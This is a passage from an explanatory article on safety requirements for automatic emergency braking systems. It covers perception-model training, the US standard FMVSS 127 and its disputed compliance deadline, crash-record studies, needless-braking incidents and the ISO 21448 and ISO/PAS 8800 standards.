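The researchers point out that their method gives no safety guarantee, and they treat false alarms as reducing efficiency without affecting the risk of collision. When a car has traffic behind it, the training needs a second term for the risk of needless braking, or it will push the network towards reporting obstacles everywhere. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) turns formal safety rules for the whole system into a score and uses it to fine-tune the network. In simulation, the resulting systems were safer than those with ordinary perception models.

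### The US standard

The American regulation, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, specifies the results a vehicle must achieve on a test track, but it sets no limit on the probability of a collision or the number of needless stops per hour.

| Requirement | Speed of the car |
|---|---|
| Braking must work when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent | above 10 and below 145 km/h |
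| Braking must work when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | above 10 and below 73 km/h |
| No contact with a stopped vehicle, driver does not brake | 10 to 80 km/h |
| No contact with a stopped vehicle, driver brakes | 70 to 100 km/h |
| No contact with a vehicle moving at 20 km/h, driver does not brake | 40 to 80 km/h |

Other tests use a braking vehicle ahead or pedestrian dummies. In tests with a stopped vehicle, the approach starts 5 seconds before the projected collision, which is 111 m away at 80 km/h. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² and takes 10 images a second would have 37 images in which to detect the vehicle in time to avoid contact, compared with 13 in the running example.

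The test conditions are also easy for cameras. The track must be dry, with no rain or fog, and the sensors must be clean. Testers may not drive towards a low sun. These rules make the tests repeatable, but they exclude several causes of long runs of misses. The standard does cover darkness, and it requires the system to detect a fault or a blocked sensor and alert the driver.

The standard includes false-activation tests for needless braking, in which the system must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment supplier 4activeSystems, describes two such tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two vehicles. The latched car in the running example brakes at about 0.8 g, so a single false alarm in either test would make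 it fail.

These tests check two well-known causes of needless braking, but they cannot measure how often the system brakes needlessly or misses an obstacle. Even 100 successful runs in a row would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in those test conditions is below about 3%.

### The dispute over the deadline

Congress ordered the standard in November 2021, and NHTSA issued the final rule in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a regulatory freeze then left manufacturers unsure whether the rule would take effect. A proposal of 24 November 2026 would delay compliance from 2029 to 2031, or to 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison explained the proposal by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

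Safety groups objected the same day. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations, argues that the industry had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a car can have AEB and still fall far short of the federal standard. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit AEB to nearly all their light vehicles. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports that they have done so. To count towards the promise, a system only had to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph,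 or by 5 mph in both. The federal standard requires the car to avoid contact, at up to 62 mph if the driver also brakes. IIHS adds that many current systems perform much better than the promise required.

A manufacturer whose cars struggle to avoid contact at night could try to meet the proposed standard by making its detector more sensitive, but the cars might then brake needlessly more often. The data on needless braking that the agency has requested would help it judge whether the standard properly balances that risk against missed obstacles.

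### Crashes prevented and needless braking on the road

Crash records are better evidence of benefit than track tests because they cover glare, rain and the other conditions drivers meet. In a 2017 study of police-reported crashes, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. In a 2022 study of systems that detect pedestrians, she found that cars with them had about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes, but she found no clear benefit on unlit roads at night.

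These results also show that real systems have much higher collision probabilities than the tiny ones in the running example. A high failure rate in emergencies can still be acceptable in a system that only assists the driver, because even a system that works half the time helps drivers who would otherwise have crashed. The same rate would not be acceptable in a car with no driver to rely on.

Needless braking is harder to count because most incidents end without a crash and never enter the records, so regulators depend largely on complaints. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 U.S. regulators closed a four-year investigation of unexpected deceleration, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. That judgement concerns how much harm the braking caused, rather than how often it happened. Even a rate that a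 single driver would hardly notice produces many incidents across a large fleet. If 695,000 cars each drove for an hour a day and stopped needlessly 0.0004 times an hour, there would be about 280 such stops a day.

### What the international standards ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) come closer to a risk-based approach. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as when a camera works poorly in glare. Manufacturers following it find the conditions that trigger these hazards, set criteria for acceptable risk, and show by analysis and testing that the remaining risk meets them. This includes looking for dangerous situations nobody has yet identified. The standard treats both needless braking and failure to brake as hazards.

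ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI components. Engineers who follow it derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, check that the training and test data suit those requirements, and support their conclusions with a structured safety argument. For a perception network, these requirements could be the limits on misses and false alarms calculated above, but the document does not give values for them.

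None of the three documents requires a formal proof. The US standard requires track tests, and under the ISO documents, manufacturers choose and justify their own evidence, which may include a proof. A proof could also help with the track tests, because the agency may choose any approach speed between 10 and 80 km/h for a stopped vehicle, and a manufacturer can test only some of them. Reachability analysis can cover the whole range if the camera model matches what the camera records on the track.
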